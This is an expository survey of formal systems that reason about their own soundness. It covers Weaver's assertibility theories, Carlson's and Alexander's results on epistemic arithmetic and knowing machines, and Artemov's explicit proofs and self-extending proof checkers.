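The boldest assumption is the right-to-left half of axiom 4, that infinitely many proofs, one for each φ(n), can be combined into a single proof of ∀n φ(n). Weaver accepts this on condition that proofs may be infinitely long, so a "perfect rational justification" may be one that nobody could read to the end. Inside A, this axiom plays the same role as the quantified rule, which added theorems to every consistent T.

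### Why capture and not release

Under the intuitionistic reading, a proof of φ → ψ shows how to turn any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. Weaver (2011), in *Truth and the liar paradox*, applies this reading to capture and release. Capture is easy to justify, because an argument compels us to accept φ only if we can recognise that it does. A proof of φ is therefore also a proof that φ has a proof.

Release requires a method for turning a proof q of the statement "p proves φ" into a proof of φ. The obvious method is to discard q and keep p. This works only if p proves φ whenever there is a proof that it does, which is release again, applied to the statement "p proves φ". If we adopted release as an axiom, we would be assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use the axiom.

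Readers objected that every rule of logic is circular in this way. A proof of φ may already use the rule "from φ infer φ ∨ ψ", and yet nobody worries about that rule. Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the liar paradox*, answers with a test. Suppose that a principle were wrong but that people used it in proofs regardless, and ask whether the argument for the principle would still work. If there is a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ or a proof of ψ, however bad the proofs are, so this rule passes. Release fails, because the argument for it needs the proofs to be correct. (Capture also relies on a property of proofs, but only on our being able to recognise them.)

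Weaver first used the test against the law that anything follows from a contradiction, which is usually defended on the grounds that contradictions have no proofs. T_A includes this law, but in arithmetic the law has another defence, which passes the test. If 0 = 1, then all numbers are equal, and since A holds of the code of 0 = 0, it holds of every code.

Excluded middle is suspect because the validity of an informal argument can depend on the validity of another, or on its own. In an example from *Truth and the liar paradox*, let φ be "the text p is not a proof of this sentence", and let p be the text "By inspection, this text is not a proof of φ". If p proved φ, it would prove a falsehood, so presumably it does not. But if inspection always settles whether a text is a proof, then p gives a correct reason for φ and is a proof after all. Weaver concludes that we can recognise a proof, but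 cannot always tell when a text is not one. Similarly, we can always confirm that a program halts if it does, but cannot always confirm that it will run forever. The puzzle does not arise for formal proofs, since they can be checked by calculation.

### The assertible liar

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that amounts to "this sentence is not assertible". T_A proves each of these lines:

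1. L ↔ ¬A⌜L⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → A⌜L⌝, by capture.
3. ¬L, from lines 1 and 2.
4. A⌜¬L⌝, from line 3 by capture.
5. A⌜L⌝ → A⌜⊥⌝, from line 4 by axiom 5, since ¬L is L → ⊥.
6. ¬¬A⌜L⌝, from lines 1 and 3.
7. ¬¬A⌜⊥⌝, from lines 5 and 6.

So L is false, and it is not the case that L is not assertible. This would lead to a contradiction if T_A could derive ¬A⌜L⌝ from ¬L, but it cannot.

With release, we could also derive ¬A⌜L⌝ from A⌜L⌝ → L and line 3, which would contradict line 6. Montague's theorem had already shown that release is inconsistent even when a weak rule replaces capture.

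Adding excluded middle makes every sentence assertible, so the predicate no longer distinguishes between sentences. Applied to A⌜L⌝, excluded middle turns line 6 into A⌜L⌝, and line 5 then gives A⌜⊥⌝. This is still not a contradiction, but by the jump axiom ⊥ → φ is assertible for every φ, so every φ is assertible too.

Line 7 is a theorem of T_A. Read classically, it would mean that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, interprets it instead to mean that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. This is weaker in intuitionistic logic, where ¬¬φ does not imply φ.

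### Every theorem is assertible

Let □ stand for provability in T_A. *Assertible soundness* is the sentence ∀g(□(g) → A(g)), "every theorem of T_A is assertible". Weaver arranges the system so that every line of a proof is a sentence and the only rule is modus ponens under universal quantifiers: from ∀n φ(n) and ∀n(φ(n) → ψ(n)), infer ∀n ψ(n). T_A can then prove assertible soundness as follows:

1. Every main axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
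2. The jump axiom is itself an axiom, so capture makes it assertible too.
3. Suppose that ∀n φ(n) and ∀n(φ(n) → ψ(n)) are assertible. By axiom 4, φ(n) and φ(n) → ψ(n) are assertible for every n. By axiom 5, ψ(n) is assertible for every n, and by axiom 4 again, ∀n ψ(n) is assertible.
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof is assertible.

The same argument proved in the truth theory CT that every theorem of PA is true, but it did not extend to CT's own theorems. A also applies to sentences that contain A, so T_A can prove that A holds of all its own theorems. The last step of the argument uses induction for a formula that contains A, and step 3 needs axioms 4 and 5 as general statements about all formulas.

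*Assertible consistency* is the theorem A⌜Con(T_A)⌝. T_A proves the general statement that, for every number g, T_A proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. By assertible soundness, it is therefore assertible of each g that it does not code such a proof. Axiom 4 combines these into the single assertible statement that no g codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is Con(T_A).

The same argument works for any sentence φ in place of 0 = 1. T_A proves, for any φ and all p, that T_A proves Prf(p, φ) → φ, so the same steps give A⌜□φ → φ⌝. T_A cannot prove its own reflection schema, but it proves that every instance of the schema is assertible.

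### How this fits with Löb's theorem

In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for MIRI, Weaver stressed that one still cannot infer a sentence from the existence of a proof of it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses □φ → φ at line 8, where T_A has only □φ → A⌜φ⌝. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T_A cannot prove Con(T_A), but the theorem does not rule out a proof of A⌜Con(T_A)⌝.

One might hope to close the gap by proving A⌜φ⌝ → φ for some useful sentences φ. But A satisfies all three derivability conditions: D1 and D3 follow from capture, and D2 is axiom 5. Löb's theorem therefore holds for A as well, and capture makes it stronger. Take a sentence K equivalent to A⌜K⌝ → φ. If K holds, capture gives A⌜K⌝, and φ follows. T_A thus proves K → φ, and hence A⌜K⌝ → A⌜φ⌝. If we now assume A⌜φ⌝ → φ, we get A⌜K⌝ → φ, which is K, and so φ. T_A therefore proves

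(A⌜φ⌝ → φ) → φ.

Merely assuming release for φ is already enough to derive φ. With ⊥ for φ, this is line 7 of the liar argument.

### A cheap proof of consistency

T_A is a conservative extension of T. Any model of T becomes a model of T_A if we let A hold of everything in it. Axioms 1 to 5 are then true because A holds on both sides of each, and capture and the jump axiom are true because their conclusions are. Induction for formulas containing A reduces to ordinary induction, since A(x) is now equivalent to x = x. Any arithmetical theorem of T_A is therefore true in every model of T, so T proves it. Conservativity can also be shown by replacing A(t) with t = t throughout each proof.

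So T_A is consistent if T is. But this argument does not rule out a proof of A⌜0 = 1⌝ in T_A, because A⌜0 = 1⌝ is true in the model just described. If someone intends to rely on sentences that T_A proves assertible, such a proof would be nearly as bad as a proof of 0 = 1.

A consistent theory can prove that a false sentence is assertible. Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). The false axiom ¬Con(PA) implies that 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, and hence in T_A. Assertible soundness then yields A⌜0 = 1⌝, although T_A is consistent if PA is.

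Σ1-soundness does not prevent this either. Let T be PA with the negation of Goodstein's theorem as an extra axiom. T is Σ1-sound, because PA would not prove Goodstein's theorem even with every true Π1 sentence added. But PA proves that, for each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. By assertible soundness and axiom 4, Goodstein's theorem is therefore assertible in T_A. Its negation is also assertible because it is an axiom, so A⌜0 = 1⌝ follows.

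### The stronger safety result

Weaver's stronger theorem assumes that T is sound. It states that if φ is a false arithmetical sentence, then T_A proves none of φ, A⌜φ⌝, A⌜A⌜φ⌝⌝ and so on. The proof constructs sets F_0, F_1, F_2, … of rejected sentences. For each i, the following rules determine F_i, working from simple sentences to complex ones:

- An equation is in F_i if its two sides have different values.
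- A⌜φ⌝ is in F_i if φ is in F_{i−1}. No sentence of this form is in F_0.
- φ ∧ ψ is in F_i if φ or ψ is, and φ ∨ ψ if both are.
- ∀n φ(n) is in F_i if φ(n) is for some n, and ∃n φ(n) if φ(n) is for all n.
- φ → ψ is in F_i if, for some j ≤ i, ψ is in F_j and φ is not.

F_0 contains exactly the sentences that are false when the numbers are the ordinary ones and everything is assertible. Each later set contains the one before, since a rejected sentence stays rejected. An arithmetical sentence is in every F_i if it is false and in none if it is true. Some examples show how the sets grow:

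| Sentence | First set that contains it |
|---|---|
| 0 = 1 | F_0 |
| ¬A⌜0 = 1⌝, which is release for 0 = 1 | F_0 |
| The liar sentence L | F_0 |
| A⌜0 = 1⌝ | F_1 |
| A⌜0 = 1⌝ ∨ ¬A⌜0 = 1⌝ | F_1 |
| A⌜A⌜0 = 1⌝⌝ | F_2 |
| ¬¬A⌜0 = 1⌝ | None |

It remains to show that no theorem of T_A is in any of the sets. Weaver leaves most of the checking to the reader, but the main cases are short.

- **Axioms of T.** They are true because T is sound, so no set contains them.
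- **Capture.** If φ → A⌜φ⌝ were rejected, some F_j would contain A⌜φ⌝ but not φ. Then φ would be in F_{j−1}, which is part of F_j.
- **Induction.** Suppose that F_j contains ∀n φ(n) but not the two premises φ(0) and ∀n(φ(n) → φ(n+1)). Take the least n with φ(n) in F_j. It is not 0, so φ(n−1) is not in F_j. But then φ(n−1) → φ(n) is in F_j, and so is the second premise.
- **The jump axiom.** If it were rejected, A⌜φ⌝ would be in some F_j for a main axiom φ, and φ would be in F_{j−1}. No main axiom is in any of the sets.
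- **Modus ponens.** If ψ is in F_i and φ is not, then φ → ψ is in F_i. So a rejected conclusion always has a rejected premise.

A false arithmetical sentence φ is in F_0, A⌜φ⌝ is in F_1, A⌜A⌜φ⌝⌝ is in F_2, and so on, so none of them is a theorem. The assumption that T is sound is necessary, because T_A includes T and so would prove any false arithmetical sentence that T proved.

### Release as a rule

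Weaver's earlier systems also had the rule "from A⌜φ⌝ infer φ", which applies only to theorems. This rule and capture are inconsistent together in classical logic but compatible in intuitionistic logic. If φ is in F_i, then A⌜φ⌝ is in F_{i+1}, so the rule never leads from an unrejected theorem to a rejected one. Therefore, if T is sound, every arithmetical sentence that T_A proves with the rule is true. But adding the rule means T_A is no longer conservative over T, since the rule allows Con(T_A) to be inferred from A⌜Con(T_A)⌝.

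The 2013 paper leaves out the rule for inferring φ from A⌜φ⌝ because it complicates assertible soundness. A proof of φ that uses the rule k times implies only that φ preceded by k + 1 occurrences of A holds. No argument could avoid this, because a system that had the rule and also proved that all its own theorems are assertible could infer A⌜φ⌝ from □φ, and then φ. It would therefore contain the self-referring rule, which makes every theory inconsistent.

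In 2011 Weaver presented the rule as the correct replacement for release. By 2025 he held that, as a global principle, it faces the same circularity objection as the implication and needs a separate justification in each setting. The collapse of the self-referring rule supports his later view.

### The versions of 2015 and 2025

*A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency* (Weaver 2015) presents PAA, a system with fewer axioms than the 2013 one. PAA keeps capture and the axiom for implication, along with the step from ∀n A⌜φ(n)⌝ to A⌜∀n φ(n)⌝ and an equivalent of the jump axiom. For conjunction it assumes only that two assertible sentences have an assertible conjunction. The other 2013 laws follow from these, except the law that an assertible disjunction has an assertible disjunct. The proofs of assertible soundness and assertible consistency never used that law, so both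 theorems still hold.

Removing the law also removes a strong claim about arithmetic, that for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation is assertible. In T_A, φ ∨ ¬φ is an axiom for arithmetical φ and so is assertible, and Axiom 1 then implies the claim for all arithmetical sentences at once. In PAA, capture still yields the claim for any one sentence, but the argument used in T_A no longer establishes it for all of them together.

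PAA is also "completely consistent", meaning it proves none of 0 = 1, A⌜0 = 1⌝, A⌜A⌜0 = 1⌝⌝ and so on. Weaver proves this with what he calls an upside-down Kripke model. In an ordinary Kripke model of intuitionistic logic, more sentences become true from one stage to the next, whereas the sets F_i can serve as stages at which fewer and fewer sentences remain acceptable.

ATM, the system of October 2025, adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness. It restricts Tarski's equivalence Tr⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ to meaningful φ, for which the equivalence is assertible. If φ is not meaningful, it is assertible that φ is not true. Whatever is assertible is meaningful.

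These axioms leave the status of the ordinary liar sentence λ, "this sentence is not true", unsettled. If λ is meaningful, then it is assertible that λ is true exactly when it is not, so 0 = 1 is assertible. If λ is not meaningful, then "λ is not true" is assertible. But that sentence is λ, so λ is meaningful, which is a contradiction. ATM therefore proves that λ is not meaningless but does not prove that it is meaningful. Weaver calls a statement like "λ is meaningful" anomalous because its negation leads to a contradiction, while the statement itself implies that 0 = 1 is assertible.

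Weaver proves ATM consistent by again building a set of rejected sentences in stages. But ATM is much weaker than T_A in another respect: it has no numbers or quantifiers, only names for sentences, so it cannot define its own proof predicate or express that all its theorems are assertible. Its consistency is evidence that the three notions can be combined without paradox, but ATM does not provide a stronger form of self-trust.

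### How much has the system certified?

A critic can object that T_A certifies very little if it cannot rule out A⌜0 = 1⌝. T_A cannot prove ¬A⌜φ⌝ for any sentence φ, because A⌜⊥⌝ implies A⌜φ⌝ and line 7 of the liar argument therefore yields ¬¬A⌜φ⌝. The model in which every sentence is assertible also shows that "every theorem is assertible" remains true if A(x) means only "x is the code of a sentence". Global reflection had the same defect before the truth predicate had any laws.

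Weaver (2025) replies in *Truth and meaningfulness* that ruling out A⌜0 = 1⌝ would make the system inconsistent. Once we decide that no compelling argument for 0 = 1 can exist, the liar argument becomes a compelling argument for 0 = 1. In his 2015 account, he compares the position to a tightrope because we avoid proving falsehoods by leaving open the possibility that they may be provable.

The reply is correct, and a stronger version needs neither the liar nor capture. If a system proves that all its theorems have some property and that 0 = 1 lacks it, then it proves that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, which is its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove both, whatever the property is. T_A proves the first for assertibility, while the Friedman–Sheard theory FS proves the second for truth. FS proves that 0 = 1 is not true, but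 it cannot consistently add that all its theorems are true.

This shows that Weaver's system could not have provided the missing assurance, but the critic's complaint stands, because every system of this kind lacks it. Defining A makes it less vague. Following Weaver's idea, Kornell (2017), in *On sequents of Σ formulas*, calls a sentence of set theory assertible if it follows, in a logic with infinitely long formulas, from a fixed theory and the true Σ sentences. The true Σ sentences are those that some procedure, possibly operating on infinite sets, could verify. Kornell proves that a Σ sentence is assertible if and only if it is true, so both capture and release hold for these sentences. The proof takes place outside the assertibility predicate, and it does not guarantee that other assertible sentences are true.

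For T_A, the guarantee comes from the sets F_i. If T is sound, every arithmetical sentence that T_A proves assertible is true. Someone who already believes T is sound can therefore treat a proof of A⌜φ⌝ as a reason to believe φ. Without that belief, the theorem "every theorem is assertible" gives them no reason to believe φ, because T_A proves it whether T is PA or PA + ¬Con(PA).

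## Knowing that one is sound without knowing one's own program

Weaver's assertibility predicate has capture but not release. Knowledge has release, because whatever someone knows is true, but it lacks capture, because they do not know every truth. Montague's theorem rules out a knowledge predicate that combines release with a rule for inferring "φ is known" from a theorem φ. Epistemic arithmetic keeps both principles by treating knowledge as an operator instead of a predicate.

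### Epistemic arithmetic

Stewart Shapiro introduced epistemic arithmetic, or EA, in 1985. It adds to the language of PA a symbol K, where Kφ means that an idealised knower knows φ. If φ contains a variable, Kφ(x) holds of a number n when the knower knows φ(n). EA has the axioms of PA, with induction for all formulas of the new language. In the version that Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, uses, it also has these axioms for all formulas φ and ψ:

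- Kφ, if φ is logically valid
- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)
- Kφ → φ
- Kφ → KKφ

EA also has Kφ as an axiom for each axiom φ above, so whenever it proves φ, it proves Kφ. In particular, it proves K(Kφ → φ), so the knower knows its own soundness.

In EA, K attaches directly to a formula, as ¬ does, so "K(x)" is ungrammatical. The diagonal lemma applies to a formula A(x) whose variable x stands for the code of a sentence, so it does not produce a liar sentence equivalent to "the knower does not know this sentence". This syntax also prevents EA from quantifying over what the knower knows. EA has the axiom Kφ → φ for each φ, but no single sentence that means "everything the knower knows is true".

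EA is a conservative extension of PA because deleting every K from a proof in EA leaves a proof in PA. The axiom Kφ → φ becomes φ → φ, the other axioms for K become equally trivial, and induction for formulas with K becomes ordinary induction.

EA also contains a copy of Heyting arithmetic, or HA, which is PA with intuitionistic logic. Gödel's translation inserts K to express the intuitionistic reading of a sentence, so that φ → ψ, for example, becomes K(φ → ψ). Nicolas Goodman proved in 1984 that EA proves the translation of a sentence only if HA proves the sentence. Robert Flagg and Harvey Friedman found a simpler proof in 1986, which translates EA back into HA. For a chosen formula C, this second translation replaces classical claims φ with claims of the form (φ → C) → C, which obey classical laws even in intuitionistic logic. Kφ becomes, roughly, the statement that the second translation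 of φ holds for every C on a suitable finite list. If EA proves Gödel's translation of φ, then HA proves (φ → C) → C for each C on the list. Choosing φ as C gives (φ → φ) → φ, and hence φ.

Deleting K no longer works once EA has axioms that are false without K, such as the epistemic version of Church's thesis. This thesis states that if the knower knows that for every x there is a y for which it knows φ(x, y), then some program computes such a y from x. Without K, the thesis would make every function definable in arithmetic computable. Halbach and Horsten (2000) show in *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT* that all arithmetical theorems of EA with this thesis follow from PA plus uniform reflection for PA, the first step of the rising hierarchy.

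### Knowing that one is some machine

Let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists. Mechanism is the claim that some program lists everything the knower knows. Since K is not a predicate, we have to state this separately for each formula φ(x):

∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e).

There are two ways for a knower to know such a thing about itself, and they differ in the order of K and ∃e:

- K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). The knower knows that it is some machine.
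- ∃e K∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e). There is a particular program that the knower knows to be its own.

William Reinhardt showed that EA is inconsistent with the claim that the knower knows its particular program. The formula x ∉ W_x, "program x does not list the number x", is enough for a contradiction, which follows in EA if, for some e, the knower knows ∀x(K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e).

1. K(e ∉ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e, with e for x.
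2. K(e ∉ W_e) → e ∉ W_e, by soundness.
3. e ∉ W_e, because by lines 1 and 2 e ∈ W_e would imply its own negation.
4. K(e ∉ W_e), because the knower knows lines 1 and 2 and can draw the same conclusion.
5. e ∈ W_e, from lines 1 and 4. This contradicts line 3.

Löb's theorem gives a more general reason. A knower with full knowledge of its program e knows Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e for every sentence φ. The right-hand side is an ordinary predicate of codes that satisfies the three derivability conditions, so it allows the self-reference that the grammar of the operator K prevents. Since the knower also knows that Kφ implies φ, it knows ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it then knows every sentence, including 0 = 1.

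If the knower knows only that some such e exists, the argument stops at line 4. Line 1 is true of e, but the knower does not know it of that particular e. From lines 1 and 3 we get ¬K(e ∉ W_e). So the knower can prove that there is a true sentence of the form e ∉ W_e that it does not know, but it cannot say which one.

This distinction matters to the dispute over whether Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that it does, and Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that a mind might be a machine without knowing which machine it is. Reinhardt conjectured that this position is consistent even for a knower that knows its own soundness. Formally, he conjectured that EA is consistent with the strong mechanistic thesis, K∃e ∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e) for every φ. Deleting K cannot prove this, because the thesis would then imply that every set definable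 in arithmetic can be listed by a program, which is false.

### Carlson's theorem

Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in 2000. Let EM be EA plus the mechanism axiom for every φ, with Kφ also an axiom whenever φ is an axiom. Carlson showed that all the axioms of EM are true of the ordinary natural numbers when Kφ means "EM proves φ". The knower is then a machine that lists the theorems of EM.

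Most of the axioms are easy to check. The theorems of EM are closed under modus ponens. A program can list the numbers n for which EM proves φ(n), so mechanism is true. If EM proves φ from certain axioms, it proves Kφ from the same axioms with K in front of them, so Kφ → KKφ is true.

The hard case is Kφ → φ, which now means that the theorems of EM are true. These axioms are true only if the theorems are, so the usual argument from the truth of the axioms to the truth of the theorems would be circular. Even K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true only if the whole of EM is consistent. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Carlson's proof took so much work because his machines had to be sound and also know that they were.

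Carlson's solution was to stratify K, replacing it with operators K^α indexed by ordinals. In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) suggests reading K^α as knowledge after time α. Only operators with smaller indices may occur inside K^α. The soundness axioms become K^α φ → φ, and Kφ → KKφ becomes K^α φ → K^β K^α φ for β > α. K^α φ now means that φ follows from the axioms in which every index is below α.

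Transfinite induction shows that the indexed soundness axioms are true. Suppose that all axioms with indices below α are true. If K^α φ holds, φ follows from these axioms and is therefore true, so K^α φ → φ is true. As in the rising hierarchy, the soundness axioms at each level cover only what follows from axioms at lower levels.

### Why the indices can be removed

Erasing indices can lead to inconsistency. The theories T_n of the rising hierarchy are sound if T is, but erasing the indices from their axioms □_n φ → φ gives the axioms of the inconsistent theory T*. The levels of that hierarchy do not all prove the same sentences about numbers. Removing the indices from K requires a proof that the corresponding levels do.

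*Fast-collapsing theories* contains a simple version of the argument, with indices below ω·ω. An indexed theory is uniform if changing the indices in an axiom without changing their order always gives another axiom. If a uniform theory proves a sentence φ whose indices are all below ω·n, where n is at least 1, then it can prove φ from axioms whose indices are all below ω·n.

For example, suppose that φ contains only the index 3, and that its proof uses axioms with the indices 3, 7, ω and ω + 5. We can replace ω by 8 and ω + 5 by 9 throughout the proof. The changed axioms are still axioms by uniformity, and the proof remains valid because its logical steps do not depend on which indices label the operators. Its conclusion is still φ, and all its indices are now below ω. Such a replacement is always possible because a proof uses only finitely many indices, and there are infinitely many natural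 numbers above any finite set of them.

So if the indices in φ are below ω·n, then K^{ω·n} φ and K^{ω·(n+1)} φ are both true if the whole indexed theory proves φ, and both false otherwise. If we use only the indices ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and give outer operators larger indices than inner ones, the choice of indices doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. Erasing the indices from an indexed proof gives an ordinary proof, and we can also put indices back into an ordinary proof. The axioms without indices are therefore true if the indexed ones are.

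This version cannot handle all of EM. The problem is the axiom K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) when φ contains more nested Ks than ψ. If φ is K(0 = 1) and ψ is 0 = 1, for example, the indexed axiom might be

K¹(K⁰(0 = 1) → 0 = 1) → (K¹K⁰(0 = 1) → K⁰(0 = 1)).

This says that a conclusion derived from axioms with the index 0 also follows from axioms with no indices, which may be false. The indices ω and ω·2 would cause no problem, because those levels agree. But uniformity requires the axiom for every choice of indices in the same order.

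Carlson therefore gives all three outer operators in this axiom the same index. He adds axioms K^α φ ↔ K^β φ for certain pairs of levels, so that the proof can move between them. The pairs come from his earlier work on ordinals, which *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) summarises. Each pair satisfies α ≤₁ β, which means that any finite set of ordinals below β has a copy below α. The copy must keep the ordinals already below α fixed and preserve both the order and ≤₁. The ordinals ε0, ε0·2, ε0·3 and so on are all related in this way.

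Uniformity now has to hold only for changes of index that preserve ≤₁ as well as the order. The argument that moved ω down to 8 still works, but the levels that agree are now the multiples of ε0. The added axioms also make any two ways of indexing a sentence with these multiples provably equivalent, which makes it possible to put indices back into an ordinary proof.

Carlson's proof uses transfinite induction up to ε0·ω, somewhat beyond what PA can prove. Alexander's simpler method needs induction only up to ω·ω, but the machine knows less. It no longer knows K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) when φ has more nested Ks than ψ, and its axioms no longer include Kφ → KKφ. It still knows its own soundness and that it is some machine, even though soundness was the only axiom for which Carlson needed the longer induction.

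Alexander's result also covers other machines. Adding an axiom to a machine changes what the machine knows, and so what K means, which can make a previously true axiom false. Mechanism stays true whatever axioms one adds, provided a program can list them, so it is safe. "The machine does not know 0 = 1" is not safe, since adding 0 = 1 would make it false. Alexander shows that if all of a machine's axioms are safe in roughly this sense, including in their indexed form, one can add knowledge of its own soundness and everything it knows will still be true.

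### What the machine still cannot prove

EM proves ¬K(0 = 1), because it has the axiom K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If K means provability in EM, this sentence means that EM is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still applies, so EM does not prove the arithmetical sentence Con(EM). To derive Con(EM) from ¬K(0 = 1), EM would have to prove that K coincides with provability in EM, but it proves only that some program lists the sentences to which K applies, without identifying the program.

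This severely limits what the machine can infer from knowing that it is sound. Suppose it knows that program e outputs φ, and e is in fact its own program. It cannot conclude φ from its soundness axioms, because it does not know that e's outputs are things it knows. Adding an axiom that e is its program would not help, because this produces a new machine with different knowledge, and by Reinhardt's argument the new machine is inconsistent.

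### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is, but does not know that it is sound. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with the axioms of EA except Kφ → φ, and with the additional axiom

∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n)

for each formula φ(x), where ⟨x, ⌜φ⌝⟩ is a single number that codes the pair. Σ(n) also contains Kφ for each of its axioms φ, and some technical axioms about logical validity. The additional axiom says that program n lists what the machine knows.

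For most n this is false. But for any n, one can write a program f(n) that lists the pairs ⟨m, ⌜φ⌝⟩ for which Σ(n) proves φ(m). Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, gives an n for which programs n and f(n) list the same pairs. For this n, the additional axiom is true when K means provability in Σ(n).

The other axioms are true by the same arguments as for EM. Because none of them is a statement that theorems are true, the proof is not circular and needs no ordinals. All the axioms of Σ(n) are true, so all its theorems are true. Kφ → φ is therefore true of the machine for every φ, but by Löb's theorem the machine knows Kφ → φ only when it already knows φ.

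A sound machine of this kind may therefore know that it is sound and has some program, or it may know its exact program, but not both. Like PA, Σ(n) can define its own proof predicate but cannot prove reflection for it. EM has the soundness axioms but cannot connect them to any particular proof predicate.

### Machines that know about one another

*Self-referential theories* extends both results to infinitely many theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, each with its own K operator for every theory in the family. Alexander arranges them in an order that a program can list and that has no infinite descending sequence. He proves that each of the following families exists, with every theory in it true:

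- Each theory knows the exact program of every theory, including its own, and knows the soundness of all the theories below it.
- Each theory knows its own soundness and that of all the theories below it. It knows the exact programs of those below it, and knows that every theory has some program.

The proof for the first family is by induction up the order, since each theory vouches only for lower ones. The proof for the second family needs a version of Carlson's stratification.

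If the theories also know some basic facts about ordinals, the order cannot have an infinite descending sequence. Suppose the theories have a predicate for "x is a notation for a computable ordinal", and T_i knows both the soundness and the exact program of T_j. Then T_i can write a program that lists everything T_j proves to be such a notation. Because T_i knows that T_j is sound, it knows that these are all notations for computable ordinals, and it can prove the same of a notation for an ordinal above all of theirs. The least ordinal above all those that T_i can certify is therefore greater than the corresponding ordinal for T_j. An infinite descending sequence of theories would then give an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. Similarly, no true theory of this kind can know both its own soundness and its own program, because its ordinal would have to be greater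 than itself.

Alexander shows that, without the ordinal predicate, some orders with infinite descending sequences allow such families. His proof is indirect. If no such order existed, one could use arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic to define the set of listable orders with no infinite descending sequence, which is known to be impossible. This result is compatible with Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem about listable sequences of theories, because the descending sequences in Alexander's orders need not be listable.

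## Explicit proofs and proof checkers that extend themselves

No sound machine of the kind just described can know both its own program and its own soundness, because it would then have reflection for everything it can prove. The problem arises when a statement says only that a proof exists, without specifying which one. For any particular number t, T proves t:φ → φ, where t:φ means that t codes a T-proof of φ. So T can define its own proof predicate exactly and still prove that the conclusion of any specific proof holds.

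### The logic of proofs

Gödel suggested in a 1938 lecture that arithmetic proves reflection in this explicit form. Sergei Artemov and Tyko Strassen proved it independently in 1992, according to *Provability of Consistency*, and Artemov went on to develop the logic of proofs. In this logic t is a term that stands for a proof, and the main axioms are:

- t:φ → φ. This is explicit reflection.
- t:(φ → ψ) → (s:φ → (t·s):ψ). The proof t·s joins t and s and adds ψ by modus ponens.
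- t:φ → !t:(t:φ). The proof !t records the calculation which checks that t proves φ.
- s:φ → (s+t):φ and t:φ → (s+t):φ. The proof s+t consists of s followed by t, and here a proof counts as proving each of its lines.

The second and third axioms are D2 and D3 with explicit proof terms. The modal logic S4 has the same laws for □, including □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem its box cannot mean "PA proves". But Artemov showed that one can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with proof terms to get a theorem of the logic of proofs. For example, □φ → □□φ becomes x:φ → !x:(x:φ).

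Self-reference does not make a sentence undecidable if the sentence names a specific proof. For any number t, there is a sentence D for which T proves D ↔ ¬(t:D), so that D amounts to "t does not prove this sentence". If t did prove D, T would prove t:D by calculation, and therefore ¬D. So if T is consistent, t does not prove D. This can be verified in T by a calculation on the single number t, so T proves D, by a proof whose code is not t. Gödel's sentence G uses □G where D uses t:D, so verifying G in this way would require checking every number.

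### Adding rules to a proof checker

In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz studied proof checkers to which users can add new rules of inference. They wanted such additions to leave the set of provable statements unchanged. Artemov argued in 1999 that whether the system can verify its own extensions depends on how one states the correctness of a new rule.

Take the rule "from φ ∨ ψ infer ψ ∨ φ", and suppose that a user has proved in T that it gives nothing new:

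□(φ ∨ ψ) → □(ψ ∨ φ).

She has a proof of a particular φ ∨ ψ. D1 gives her □(φ ∨ ψ), and her theorem gives □(ψ ∨ φ). To get ψ ∨ φ, she needs the reflection rule. Adding that rule to T produces a larger system, whose proofs □ does not cover. Using the same method on the larger system's proofs requires a second reflection rule, then a third, and so on. This sequence of rules is the rule with levels again, and even a Σ1-sound T cannot prove that the first level adds no theorems.

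With explicit proofs, the user writes a program f that converts proofs, and proves in T that

x:(φ ∨ ψ) → f(x):(ψ ∨ φ)

for every x. Given a proof p of φ ∨ ψ, she can compute f(p), which is a T-proof of ψ ∨ φ. There is no tower, because T can verify the program f and needs no new rule to use its output.

The drawback is that the result is an ordinary T-proof, so it can be no shorter than the shortest T-proof of the same sentence. Solovay's sentence Φ, which the reflection rule yields in one more line, would still need a T-proof too large to write down. To avoid producing that proof, a checker would have to accept p together with the theorem about f, without running f.

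### Does PA prove its own consistency?

Artemov has since used explicit proofs to argue that PA proves its own consistency. By a selector proof of a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), …, Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, means a program s together with a PA-proof of

∀x s(x):F(x).

PA then proves each F(n) by computing s(n) and applying explicit reflection. If the premise were only ∀x □F(x), this conclusion would require PA to be Σ1-sound.

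For consistency, F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Given a PA-proof D, the program s writes out the argument by which PA proves its finite parts consistent. This argument uses a formula Tr_n that defines truth for formulas of complexity up to n, where n is the maximum complexity of the lines in D. PA can prove that s always succeeds. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* extends the method to ZF.

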